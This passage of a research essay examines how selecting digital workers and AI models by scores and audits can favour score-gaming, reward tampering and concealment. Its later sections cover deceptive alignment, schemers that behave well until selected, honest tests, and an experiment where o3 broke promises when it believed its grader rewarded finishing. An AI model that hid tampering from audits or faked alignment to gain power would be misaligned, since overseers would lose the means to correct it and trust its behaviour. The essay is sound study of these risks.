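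El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise and fall when quality has a ceiling and gaming follows a power law, which has an even heavier tail than the log-normal. They suggest a rule of thumb for how selective an employer can safely be. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, it should not pick from a smaller top fraction than

√(1/ρ² − 1)

The rule gives about half of all candidates for ρ = 0.89 and 14 percent for ρ = 0.99. It is far too cautious for the log-normal example, where the top 4 percent was a good choice, but it shows how little a high correlation guarantees. In another constructed case, gaming has the heaviest tails among the worst candidates. Harder selection then makes expected quality fall without limit, even though gaming averages zero at every level of quality.

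Whether a real score has heavy tails depends on how workers can raise it. Tampering with the score is a more plausible source of heavy tails than charming the reviewer. A lawyer can charm a reviewer only so much, so the effect of charm on scores probably has a light tail. Most lawyers cannot alter the firm's records at all, but one who can might be able to enter any number she likes.

The available evidence concerns something more like flattering the grader than changing the grade. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, AI systems that grade other models' answers in place of human judges. The grades mostly looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for texts that would earn extreme grades found only small gains. But none of those texts could change a grade after the model had given it, so the result is not evidence about workers who can change their grades.

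Light-tailed error is also not enough if gaming depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only middling candidates, those within one standard deviation of average quality, have any error in their scores. That error is normally distributed with mean zero, but its standard deviation is twice that of quality, so nearly all the highest scores go to middling candidates. However high the employer sets the bar, the expected quality of those selected cannot end up much more than one standard deviation above average. An employer might face this if excellent lawyers don't need to game their scores and hopeless ones don't know how.

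Capping how much gaming can add to a score removes the problem of heavy tails. If no trick can add more than 1 point, a template that scores 4.3 has a quality of at least 3.3, however the gaming is distributed below the cap. A check that rejects implausible results imposes such a cap, since a worker who can edit the records must stop at the highest figure the employer will believe. But capping the total score is risky. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI trading stocks would have no reason to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were cut off at a fixed limit. Similarly, a ceiling on lawyers' scores would hide the difference between a very good template and an exceptional one.

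### Making an audit part of the job

The calculations so far treat each candidate's habits as fixed, but workers who want to be copied may change their behaviour when they learn what they are judged on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. They discuss proposals to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

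In their model, a worker divides her time between a measured task and an unmeasured one. An hour on either takes the same effort, and she is willing to work up to a certain point without extra pay. Her work is worth nothing to the employer if she neglects the unmeasured task completely. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, makes an hour on it worth more to her than an hour on the other, so she spends all her time on it. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage with no bonus. She then has no reason to prefer either task, and divides her time as the employer asks.

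The result is this stark because the two tasks compete fully for her attention. If doing one makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task does less damage and may even help. For example, drafting carefully might also give a lawyer a better idea of what to advise her clients.

Trainees have reason to prepare for an audit once its result influences whom the firm copies. A trainee who hopes to become a template has perhaps a million successors at stake, so she has a very strong incentive to do well. If the firm ranks trainees partly by how clean their audits look, an hour spent on looking clean may help her more than an hour spent advising clients. A tamperer can use that hour to move her habit to a place that auditors don't inspect. A non-tamperer also has reason to spend it rehearsing, so the firm loses work from honest trainees too. The audit becomes less informative, because a good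 result reflects preparation as well as good conduct.

Workers who know nothing about the criterion will not respond to it in this way. But if lineages already differ in how they divide their effort, the firm will copy those that happen to put more into whatever it measures, and over repeated rounds of copying the workforce will shift as though everyone had responded to the bonus.

The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is probably a pass mark, with no extra credit for a cleaner result. Trainees would still prepare until they felt sure of passing, but they would gain nothing by preparing more. The firm could also choose at random among trainees who passed the audit and scored high enough, which would limit the damage from heavy-tailed gaming as well. This would be wasteful if gaming were normally distributed, since the highest scorer would then be the best choice. The fixed wage also works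 only because the worker in the model is willing to do as the employer asks when she has nothing to lose. That assumption fits a worker who prefers not to tamper better than it fits a concealer, who would still gain from tampering.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and paying bonuses only in the first. This should be unusually easy with digital workers, since a firm could assign two copies of the same lawyer to the two jobs. The firm would also need to choose the template for each job separately, because a lineage that does well under bonuses may be a poor choice for work that nobody can measure.

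The other remedy is to restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict private business during working hours most tightly where the work is hardest to measure. Wireheading at work is a private activity of this kind, so a firm with only a few reliable ways to block reward editing should use them first on workers like its contract lawyers, whose mistakes may take years to reach a court, rather than on workers whose output it can check every day.

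## Cases where screening produced organisms that pass the screen

A firm that can't block reward editing has to screen for it, and will probably repeat the screen each time it chooses whom to copy. Nobody has yet done this with digital workers, but researchers have studied repeated screening of self-copying programs, weeds in rice fields and simulated research groups. In each case, the population came to pass the screen without becoming what the screener wanted, and none of its members planned this.

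### Programs that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, a software environment in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Avida feeds the programs numbers, and programs that do certain calculations with them run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how programs evolve to withstand harmful mutations, but improvements in copying speed were confusing his results. He therefore set the system to pause at every mutation and measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. He removed the mutant if the mutation had made it copy itself faster.

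Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that copying speeds then levelled off for a time before beginning to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same numbers. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers, so they seemed harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

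Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of numbers as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because some programs randomly did the useful calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it copied faster from then on. Ofria stopped the rise by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that was about to copy faster than its ancestors.

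A program could pass the second test by chance because it faced the test only when it mutated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program that does the calculations half the time copies 10 percent faster than its rivals. Half of these mutants fail the test, but exact copies of the survivors never face it. After eight generations the survivors have made up the loss, since 0.5 × 1.1⁸ is about 1.07. If Ofria had tested every copy in every generation, their relative fitness would have been 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, and they would have died out. An employer could make the same mistake with a trainee who tampers in half of her sessions. She has an even chance of passing an audit of one session, and if she passes and the firm makes a million copies without auditing them, they will all have her habit.

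The test also had the flaw of removing only mutants that copied too fast, so a mutant passed if it seemed not to copy at all. Ofria could have removed those mutants too without harming the experiment, since a program that really never copies leaves no descendants.

Randomising a test is sometimes enough to stop organisms from exploiting it. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so some agents did very well by expecting the opposite of whatever they had just eaten, while ignoring almost everything they could sense. The researchers solved the problem by shuffling the order. This worked because the trick depended entirely on the order, whereas Ofria's programs could still pass a randomised test by luck. Predictable tests may also be easier to pass. In one of Eicher's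 simulations, making the questions on an alignment test more similar to one another raised the population's average fitness by 0.137, and the population settled quickly.

Ofria's story is an anecdote. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising results, received more than 90 and published the best. The account is first-hand, since Ofria is a co-author, but it includes no measurements or number of runs. The magazine Discover (2005), which interviewed Ofria years earlier, covers only the first stage. In its version, the programs stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test, whereas in Lehman and colleagues' version they stopped copying themselves. The story is good evidence that screening can have this effect, but little evidence of how often it does.

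The experiment resembles the copying of digital workers in that descendants inherit their parents' software, the test happens apart from ordinary activity, and the experimenter removes whatever fails. But Ofria was trying to remove faster copying, which was an advantage, so every program that got past the test benefited. A worker who hides tampering from an audit benefits in the same way only if the tampering also raises her score.

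The amount of variation also differs. An Avida program can produce tens of thousands of copies within minutes, some with random mutations. When a firm makes exact copies of a few templates, there is much less variation for selection to act on. But a worker who can think about audits doesn't need a random mutation to find a way to pass them.

Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that tampered with the scoring. Researchers were using an evolutionary method to repair faulty software, and they graded each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the grading software then gave every candidate full marks, so the one that deleted them gained no advantage. Similarly, a digital worker who broke her employer's scoring system for everyone would not be copied more than the others as a result, but the employer could no longer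 use the scores to tell good workers from bad ones.

### Weeds that look like rice

Barnyard grass is one of the worst weeds of rice. It usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but a form that grows in Chinese rice paddies stands upright and has green stems, like rice. The resemblance is closest in seedlings, and farmers have difficulty telling the two apart. In the 1930s, the Soviet botanist Nikolai Vavilov proposed that weeds adapt to resemble crops. Farmers who weed by hand pull up whatever stands out, and the plants they miss produce the next generation.

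Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes a genetic study of this idea. Longjiang Fan's team sequenced the genomes of 328 barnyard grass plants from the Yangtze basin and sorted the plants into mimics, non-mimics and a mixed group. The mimics were less genetically diverse, as expected if they descended from a few plants that escaped weeding. The team estimated that the mimics and non-mimics separated about 1,000 years ago. It also found signs of selection in parts of the mimics' genomes containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of them, *LAZY1*, helps control how far the side shoots lean from vertical.

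The genomes are good evidence that selection acted on the plants' shape, but they don't show that farmers caused it. A population can also lose diversity because only a few plants happened to colonise a new area. The case for hand weeding depends partly on the traits themselves, since upright growth and green stems would mislead a person looking for weeds. It also depends on the date, since farmers may have weeded more thoroughly under the Song dynasty as China's economic centre shifted towards the Yangtze, the population grew quickly, and rice became the staple grain.

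According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, common barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the mimic never became widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the country's main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, who worked on the study, speculates that this is because American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand, but other regional differences could also explain it.

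More than one species of barnyard grass may mimic rice. A second, *oryzicola*, is a weed of Asian rice fields and in many respects resembles rice more than it does common barnyard grass. Botanists once classed it as a variety of common barnyard grass, but *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* treats it as a separate species with a different number of chromosome sets. It has spread to rice-growing areas around the world.

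Unlike Ofria's programs, the weeds don't respond to being tested. A mimic seedling looks like rice whether or not a farmer is watching. Farmers fail to remove it because they weed by appearance, but it does harm by competing with the rice. Mimics among digital workers would arise in the same way.

Barnyard grass produces roughly one generation a year, so a thousand years is about a thousand rounds of selection. A firm that copied its workers daily would get through that many in less than three years. But the weeds had large populations with plenty of natural variation, so a firm with few templates might see much less change in the same number of rounds.

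### Research groups that never cheat

Scientists are also selected by a score, because universities often hire and promote them by the number of papers they publish. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 research groups to find out how this would affect research methods. They assumed that nobody cheats and that nobody changes methods in response to incentives.

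Each group tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. It has some power *W*, which is its chance of detecting a true effect, and puts in some effort *e*, between 1 and 100, to avoid errors. It wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability

α = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

More effort reduces false positives, but careful work takes longer, so groups complete fewer studies. Groups can publish every new positive result but no new negative ones. At each step, the simulation removes one of the older groups. It then picks ten groups at random, and the one that has earned the most from its publications founds a new group. The new group inherits the founder's methods, occasionally with a small random change.

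With power fixed at 0.8 and no attempts to repeat earlier work, the formulas imply the following:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 10 | 27% | 26 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In the simulation, effort fell towards the minimum. The decline would be easy to mistake for chance early on, but it should speed up, because a group that lowers its effort from 75 to 74 publishes only 0.6 percent more, while a group that goes from 10 to 9 publishes 6.6 percent more.

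Smaldino and McElreath then allowed groups to repeat each other's studies, and a group whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned for publishing it. Effort still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful groups could earn more on average than careless ones. But some careless groups were never caught, and those earned the most. Carelessness kept spreading because the highest earner in each sample founded the new group.

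The same thing could happen in a firm that copies only its top scorer. Suppose it has ten honest lawyers who each score 100 and ten tamperers who each score 110 if no audit catches them and zero if one does. If each tamperer has a 50 percent chance of being caught, tamperers average 55. A firm that copied workers in proportion to their scores would cut the tamperers' share from a half to about 35 percent in one round. But at least one tamperer escapes 99.9 percent of the time, so a firm that copies only the top scorer will nearly always copy a tamperer. More aggressive selection can therefore change which type of worker is fittest, as well as how fast that type takes over.

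The simulation has held up well. Florian Kohrt rewrote it from the published description without first looking at the original code. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports that most results matched, but that an error in the original code kept groups from using their own inherited replication rates. In the corrected version, nearly all research is replication after about 730,000 steps, because careless replications are easy to publish. Careless new research then takes over, and the false-positive rate again reaches 67 percent.

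The model assumes that lower effort always produces more papers, and this assumption drives the decline. The real-world evidence is less direct. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering studies from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was only 24 percent and had not improved, despite decades of advice to use larger samples. This fits their argument, but it would also fit if researchers were deliberately running small studies to publish more.

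### Removing the worst groups and changing the rest

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) added random audits to the same model in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*. The auditors know a group's exact false-positive rate and close the group if it is among the worst third. Barnett and colleagues also assume that an audited group, and the groups directly related to it by descent, respond by putting in more effort. The results below are for one audit every 75 rounds.

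| What follows an audit | Runs that avoid the collapse in quality |
|---|---|
| No audits take place | 0.2% |
| Closures, but nobody changes effort | 0.4% |
| Closures, and effort rises by 1 point | 100% |
| Closures, and effort rises by 5 points | 71% |
| No closures, and effort rises by 5 points | 90% |
| Closures, and effort rises by 10 points | 9% |

Closing bad groups achieved almost nothing by itself, partly because closures were rare. One audit in three ended in a closure, so auditors closed about one group every 225 rounds, while ordinary selection replaced one every round. A firm that audited all its workers each time would remove far more of them. The audits worked only when they changed the surviving groups' behavior by a small amount. Groups that raised their effort by 10 points published so much less that their competitors replaced them.

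Barnett and colleagues assumed that audited groups would become more careful. If the groups had instead made their errors harder to find, the same model would presumably have produced a very different table.

### Drug tests and the people who take them

Drug testing is probably the closest human equivalent to auditing private reward, because drugs raise reward directly and a test detects only some of them. All prisons in England and Wales had introduced mandatory tests by March 1996. Cannabis can remain detectable for weeks but heroin for only about three days, so cannabis users had a reason to switch to heroin. The Independent reported at the time that the number of prisoners taking hard drugs had risen by 80 percent since testing began.

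Edgar and O'Donnell's *Mandatory Drug Testing in Prisons* found less switching from cannabis to heroin among 148 recently tested prisoners in five prisons. Although 57 percent thought testing would push people to make that switch, very few had begun using heroin because of it. Of the 111 who had used drugs in custody, 30 said they had stopped completely. These are prisoners' own accounts, and some may have been reluctant to admit using heroin. *Impact of Mandatory Drug Testing in Prisons* (Singleton, Pendry and colleagues, 2005) also concluded that testing discouraged drug use, based partly on most prisoners saying they were very unlikely to use drugs in future.

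The evidence for switching is stronger for synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that imitate cannabis and that standard tests long failed to detect. Ralphs, Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Adding Spice to the Porridge*, cite figures from prisons in England and Wales, where seizures of these drugs rose from 15 in 2010 to 430 in the first seven months of 2014, while seizures of traditional drugs fell. They conclude from their own interviews and observations in one English prison that prisoners used synthetic cannabinoids mainly to avoid detection. Lines, Howells and Webb, in *Drugs, Prisons and ‘Unintended Consequences’*, cite a study for the prison service which found that these drugs were twice as common among prisoners at release as at admission, and that no other drug was more common at release than at admission. But prison differs from life outside in many ways besides testing,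 and synthetic cannabinoids are also easier to smuggle because they have little smell.

Researchers at CESAR, the University of Maryland's drug research centre, took urine samples that courts, prisons and probation services had already screened and retested them for many more drugs. In Washington, DC, between a quarter and a third of the young men had recently used synthetic cannabinoids, and The Washington Times (2013) reports that the rate was surprisingly high among those who had passed the ordinary screen. But none of the 193 samples CESAR retested from two Ohio prisons contained synthetic cannabinoids.

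When CESAR retested samples from a probation programme in Indiana, it found a probable illicit drug in almost half of the 99 that had passed the original drug screen. But synthetic cannabinoids were about as common in the samples that had failed, so using them was not a reliable way to pass. The retest was also more sensitive, and some people may have passed the first screen because they had taken only a little.

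These studies give good reason to think that some people choose their drugs to pass tests, and many users say they do. But none of the studies compares people who face tests with similar people who don't, so they don't establish how many people switched drugs because of testing, or whether more people switched than quit.

### Changed habits and changed populations

A prisoner who switches drugs is the same person with a new habit. Farmers who pull up red-stemmed weeds don't change any plant's color, but they leave green-stemmed plants to supply the next generation. In the Price equation, the prisoner's switch belongs to the term for changes within individuals, and the weeding to the covariance term. Both processes affect designer drugs, because makers keep altering their compounds to evade laws and tests, as *Designer drugs 2015* describes, and buyers return to the products that let them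 pass.

Both processes can happen in a digital workforce and may leave the same audit records, but they usually work at different speeds. If workers respond to the announcement of a new audit, the number of failures can drop the same day. Selection changes the workforce only as fast as the firm deletes and copies workers. Keeping an audit's method secret does little against selection, which can favor workers that pass without knowing they are being tested, as it did with Ofria's programs.

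Selection requires inherited differences but not intent. If a firm makes exact copies of one template and never saves their later changes, the copies differ only through luck and what each has learned since it started, so audits have no inherited differences to select among. If copies or templates do have inherited differences, repeated audits can make a very rare trait common, although any single audit can only pass tamperers who already have a way through it. Suppose that one tamperer in a million has a habit that always passes, and that each round of audits removes half of the other tamperers. After about 20 rounds, the rare kind makes up half of all remaining tamperers. If each round removes only 5 percent of the others, this takes about 270 rounds.

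The screen must also miss something that matters. Ofria's test used different numbers from those in the main environment, and farmers judged weeds by appearance. The difference in Ofria's test disappeared once he compared the programs' copying speeds under their normal running conditions, so selection could no longer act on it. An employer would find this harder, because Ofria could measure copying speed directly, while ordinary work gives no direct measure of private reward.

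## The analogy with deceptive alignment in AI systems

Developers of AI systems are in much the same position as this employer. They can reward a model for behaving well, but a model with other goals might behave just as well during training and testing in order to keep those goals and pursue them later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A lawyer who hides her wireheading until the firm has chosen its template is doing something similar, though the comparison holds for only some kinds of wireheader. Researchers have worked out the conditions for deceptive alignment in some detail and have run experiments on real models.

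### The conditions, checked against a wireheader

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, illustrates deceptive alignment with an agent that can go to A or B once in each of five episodes. The trainers want it to go to A, the agent wants to go to B, and training covers only the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, the trainers modify it to go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, they leave it unmodified, and it can go to B in the other three.

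An agent has reason to behave like this only if three conditions hold:

1. It has a goal that extends past the next modification.
2. It knows that training selects for a particular goal, and has some idea what that goal is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a similar list but adds a motive. His "schemer" performs well in training because it expects this to bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. He gave a gut estimate of about 25 percent for the chance that the standard training methods of 2023 would produce a schemer when used on a model that pursues goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

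A wireheader meets the first condition only if she cares about reward she will receive after the audit. If she wants as much reward as possible right now, she will tamper in front of the auditors. Hubinger and colleagues likewise conclude that a model whose goals don't extend past its next modification will always pursue them immediately. They are unsure why training would produce longer-term goals, but think this is most likely when the task requires planning across episodes. Brain emulations would have such goals from the start, since most people care about next year.

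An emulated lawyer would also know about the selection, since it would presumably have agreed to it. An AI worker might have to work it out. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model could do so. Training could build up the knowledge gradually, because each small piece of information about what gets rewarded may improve the model's score. The model could also learn about its situation from the material it works on. For example, a model that forecasts the price of technology shares may need data on current AI, and may learn from it how developers train models like itself. A mimic doesn't need this knowledge, because it developed its way of passing audits without thinking about them. The theory of deceptive alignment therefore applies to concealers but not to mimics.

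The third condition concerns what a worker expects, so a worker who wrongly believes that audits will stop next month also has a reason to hide until then. Hubinger and colleagues add that the condition holds automatically if the threat is that training won't select the model, because that threat disappears once the model is selected. A trainee who hopes to become a template is in nearly this position. The firm can still withdraw her template later, but by then she may have a million copies at work.

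Many concealers, however, don't have to wait for their reward. The agent in the example gives up B twice to get it three times later, whereas a lawyer who wireheads every afternoon, when nobody inspects, gives up very little. But her daily wireheading slightly lowers her output, which enough testing might reveal. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model that pursues its own goal alongside the trainers' goal similarly makes sacrifices and mistakes that training can act on. If it sets its own goal aside completely for as long as training lasts, that goal has almost no effect on its behaviour, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Likewise, a lawyer who abstains until the firm has chosen her has the same record as a non-tamperer.

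Carlsmith doubts that setting a goal aside would protect it, because training keeps adjusting a model even while it performs well. He imagines stacking bricks in the desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine modifies all his neurons to make him better at stacking. He might end up obsessed with bricks, or at least preferring different charities. This is less of a problem for a digital worker, because saving her as a template preserves her goals exactly, and she only has to keep them until then. But if her training takes years, she learns from her private reward throughout, and her wish to wirehead could fade or grow before anyone saves her.

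The consequences for a worker who gets caught also differ. Hubinger and colleagues point out that modifying a model after it misbehaves might improve its planning instead of its goals, so that it stops making detectable mistakes. An employer who retrains a tamperer runs the same risk. Deleting her avoids that risk in her case, though her colleagues may learn from her example.

### Which motives survive selection

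The behavioural selection model, from 2025, is about which motives lead a mind to act in ways that preserve those motives in it. This is a broader question than whether the mind is deceptive.

The model treats a mind as a collection of patterns that each push it toward certain actions. In a cleaning robot, one pattern might push it to reach for any litter in view. A motive is a pattern that pushes the mind toward actions predicted to bring about a particular result. Training strengthens the patterns behind actions that earned reward. A pattern has influence to the extent that the mind would act differently without it.

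To predict which patterns will end up with influence, one draws a causal diagram. Suppose a model is learning to write code, and its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a grade from a reward model. Its actions affect the test results and the grade, which determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns have influence once the developer releases the model. One can then ask which actions a given motive would lead to and how much those actions would increase that motive's later influence.

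Suppose a model's motive is to have a high number in the log file where the developer records rewards. If the model can edit the file, it will, but training won't strengthen the motive as a result, because training uses the reward itself rather than the number in the file. If the model can't edit the file, it can raise the number only by writing good code, so training strengthens the motive. Whether selection favours this motive therefore depends on what the model can do.

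A digital worker's private reward is like the log file. The firm copies workers by their scores, so a lawyer who raises her private reward directly gets no more copies for it. But while a lock prevents her from doing that, she has to draft good contracts to feel satisfied. The firm copies her for those contracts, and her copies inherit her wish for satisfaction by whatever means. A firm could spend years selecting excellent lawyers who would all start wireheading once the lock failed. Editing the score is different, because copying does depend on the score.

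Several kinds of motive can produce the best possible behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which extends the model, calls a mind a "fitness-seeker" if it wants to be selected or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. Schemers want selection as a means to a more distant goal. A mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing reviewers, can also produce the same behaviour. Developers can sometimes tell these motives apart with an "honest test", which openly offers the AI high reward for doing something the developers plainly don't want.

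| What the mind wants | Why it performs well in training | What it does in an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| High reward now | Performing well brings reward | Misbehaves and takes the reward |
| To be in use after release | Performing well gets it released | Behaves well, to avoid notice |
| Power for some distant purpose | Release is a step towards power | Usually behaves well, to avoid notice |
| A mixture of narrower things | Together they match what training rewards | Depends on the mixture |

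Training can't favour one of these motives over another when they lead to identical behaviour, so which one develops must depend on other factors. Redwood Research suggests that schemers take an unnecessary step in their reasoning, because they seek selection only as long as it serves their real goal. That condition never affects their behaviour in training, so it may disappear, leaving a mind that simply wants to be selected. A mixture of narrow motives avoids this extra reasoning but may do badly on a task for which it has no suitable motive.

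Testing before release adds another round of selection. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 candidate models want reward now, 10 want to be released, and 30 want to do the job as intended. A test run in good faith catches 90 percent of the first group, 10 percent of the second and none of the third, and the developer discards every model it catches. That leaves 6, 9 and 30 models in the three groups. The share of models with bad motives has fallen from 70 percent to 33 percent, so the test was well worth running. But among the models with bad motives, the share that want to be released has risen from about 14 percent to 60 percent.

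Discarding models is expensive, and a developer in a race may prefer to retrain the ones it catches and test them again. Redwood Research worries most about this case. A model that wants reward might learn only to distrust such offers, or training might turn it into one that wants to be released. The essay describes a bad choice for developers between using a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs, and losing the race. It also notes that honest tests work only on models that believe the offer.

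The behavioural selection model includes a "wireheader", a mind that cares about internal signals which training has tied to success, much as human happiness is tied to things that once helped people survive. The signals it wants neither cause selection nor result from it. It should mostly behave like a mind that wants reward, but it would choose to enter the experience machine, where it could have the signals without the success. The two presumably behave alike only while the signals stay tied to success. A digital worker who can edit her own signals can also have them without the success, and her behaviour in training, before she had this ability, is weak evidence of whether she will use it.

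### Where a wireheader differs from a schemer

A model that wants reward depends on its trainers to provide it. Carlsmith sees some advantage in this, because people who know what a model wants can predict and direct it. Suppose they ask it to find a security flaw that they could recognise but couldn't find themselves. A model that wants reward for the current task has no reason to withhold the flaw, whereas a schemer might hide it for later use. A lawyer who would like to wirehead but can't is similarly useful, because she can get satisfaction only by drafting as well as she can. Once she controls her private reward, the employer can no longer motivate her this way. It can still threaten to delete her, which gives her a reason to do acceptable work and hide her wireheading.

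A wireheader may also have no use for power. Carlsmith considers a model that cares only about the next few months, when no AI could seize power for at least six months. It has no reason to help other AIs prepare to seize power, and would report their plans if it were rewarded for doing so. Redwood Research thinks such a model would probably also report misbehaviour by another copy of itself, since it gains nothing from the copy's success. Similarly, a lawyer who wants bliss this afternoon has little reason to weaken the audits that next year's copies will face. Spurs who care about their whole lineage might weaken those audits, but that concern is separate from the wish to wirehead.

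This is less reassuring if a wireheader wants her bliss to last, because she then needs hardware, electricity and protection from deletion for as long as she hopes to enjoy it. Carlsmith mentions a related case, a model that wants nobody ever to change its recorded reward. Such a model would have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, even though it earned the reward in a single short episode.

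Satisfaction might also bring out other motives. Redwood Research considers a model that wants to be in use and has just been released. It has little more to gain soon, so a weak concern for the distant future may start to guide more of its behaviour. A wireheader whose reward is at its maximum could be in the same situation if she has any other concerns left. Whether she would be depends on how wireheading affects motivation, which the theory doesn't settle.

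Emulations also differ from AI systems in that they have a human brain's pleasures and at least some of the usual desire for them, while an AI system may not want reward at all. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but as Carlsmith points out, this doesn't settle what goals it creates in the model. An AI system may have learned to write good contracts without wanting reward, and then access to its reward would not tempt it.

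### Objections to the theory

Much of the case for expecting schemers, models that perform well as a step towards power, is a counting argument. Almost any long-term goal, whether paperclips, staples or happiness, could make a model a schemer, but only a few goals make a model perform well for the sake of the task or the reward. There are therefore many more possible schemers than possible models of other kinds, so training might seem more likely to produce one.

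The weakness of this argument is that training doesn't pick goals at random. Carlsmith compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants in the area for every Mexican one, but this matters much less if Bob prefers Mexican food. Carlsmith relies more on a vaguer version, in which he claims only that a model could become a schemer in many ways and that the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits this isn't especially principled. He also notes that evolution selected people for reproducing, yet comparatively few people try to have as many children as possible to gain power for their values.

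A related argument holds that training favours simple goals, and that so many goals could lead to scheming that at least one is bound to be simpler than an honest goal. Carlsmith estimates that a model would save little capacity this way. If 1 percent of its capacity holds 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up a millionth of the total. The model probably needs those concepts for its work anyway, which would make the saving even smaller.

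The counting argument is even weaker for digital workers. A firm chooses its templates from a limited number of scanned people or trained models, and it can partly learn their goals from their histories. If most people would refuse to wirehead, the number of conceivable motives for hiding wireheading hardly matters.

Another objection is that the outcome of training may depend on the order of events. The behavioural selection model judges motives by whether they lead to the behaviour that selection favours most, but a mind may never try that behaviour. If trainers penalise a model early on for one way of cheating, it may never attempt a subtler version that would have received more reward. Current models probably never learn some kinds of cheating that training would have rewarded, because they never happened to try them. A worker who never discovers how to edit her reward will likewise pass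 every audit. But the order of events can also do harm. Carlsmith notes that a model which acquires a schemer's goal early might keep it, even if training would otherwise have favoured a different kind of model.

Reflection is probably the most serious omission. A mind can think about its motives, or discuss them with its copies, and change them in ways that nobody selected. Culture shapes much of what people want, and copies that share notes or memory could develop something like a culture. Redwood Research expects the wish for reward to be unstable under reflection. A goal confined to the present gives a mind little reason to preserve that goal, so a long-term goal mixed in with it may come to dominate. "Reward" is also an awkward goal for a mind that could take full control of the process that assigns it.

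A successful wireheader is in that situation. On reflection, she might decide to secure her bliss for centuries, which would make her more dangerous. She might also decide, as Tomasik's agents do, that she never wanted the feeling for its own sake, and go back to work. Neither theory predicts which she would do. The theories are more useful for identifying motives consistent with a clean record than for estimating how likely each motive is.

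### Evidence from language models

A model that tries to please its grader and a model that tries to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and papers that gave them opposite beliefs. Some copies were taught that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others were taught the reverse. The researchers did not use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a conflict as a test and act accordingly.

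Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The models faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but they needed that tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
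|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version also responded much more strongly than the early one in a second task, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator. On neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions increasingly followed the grader over users, developers and an invented European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the others.

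These results are good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks the grader wants, but they don't show why it cares. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, as a schemer would. The grader's judgement corresponds to a digital worker's score, so a model that follows it is closer to a worker who games her score than to one who wireheads. Africa and Ting's self-grading models are more like workers who wirehead, since they could set their own reward.

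Training a model to cheat on tests made it more sensitive to the grader in general. On one question of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A lawyer who learned to exploit one flaw in her firm's scoring might similarly start to look for others, though the size of the effect seems hard to predict because it differed so much between the two models.

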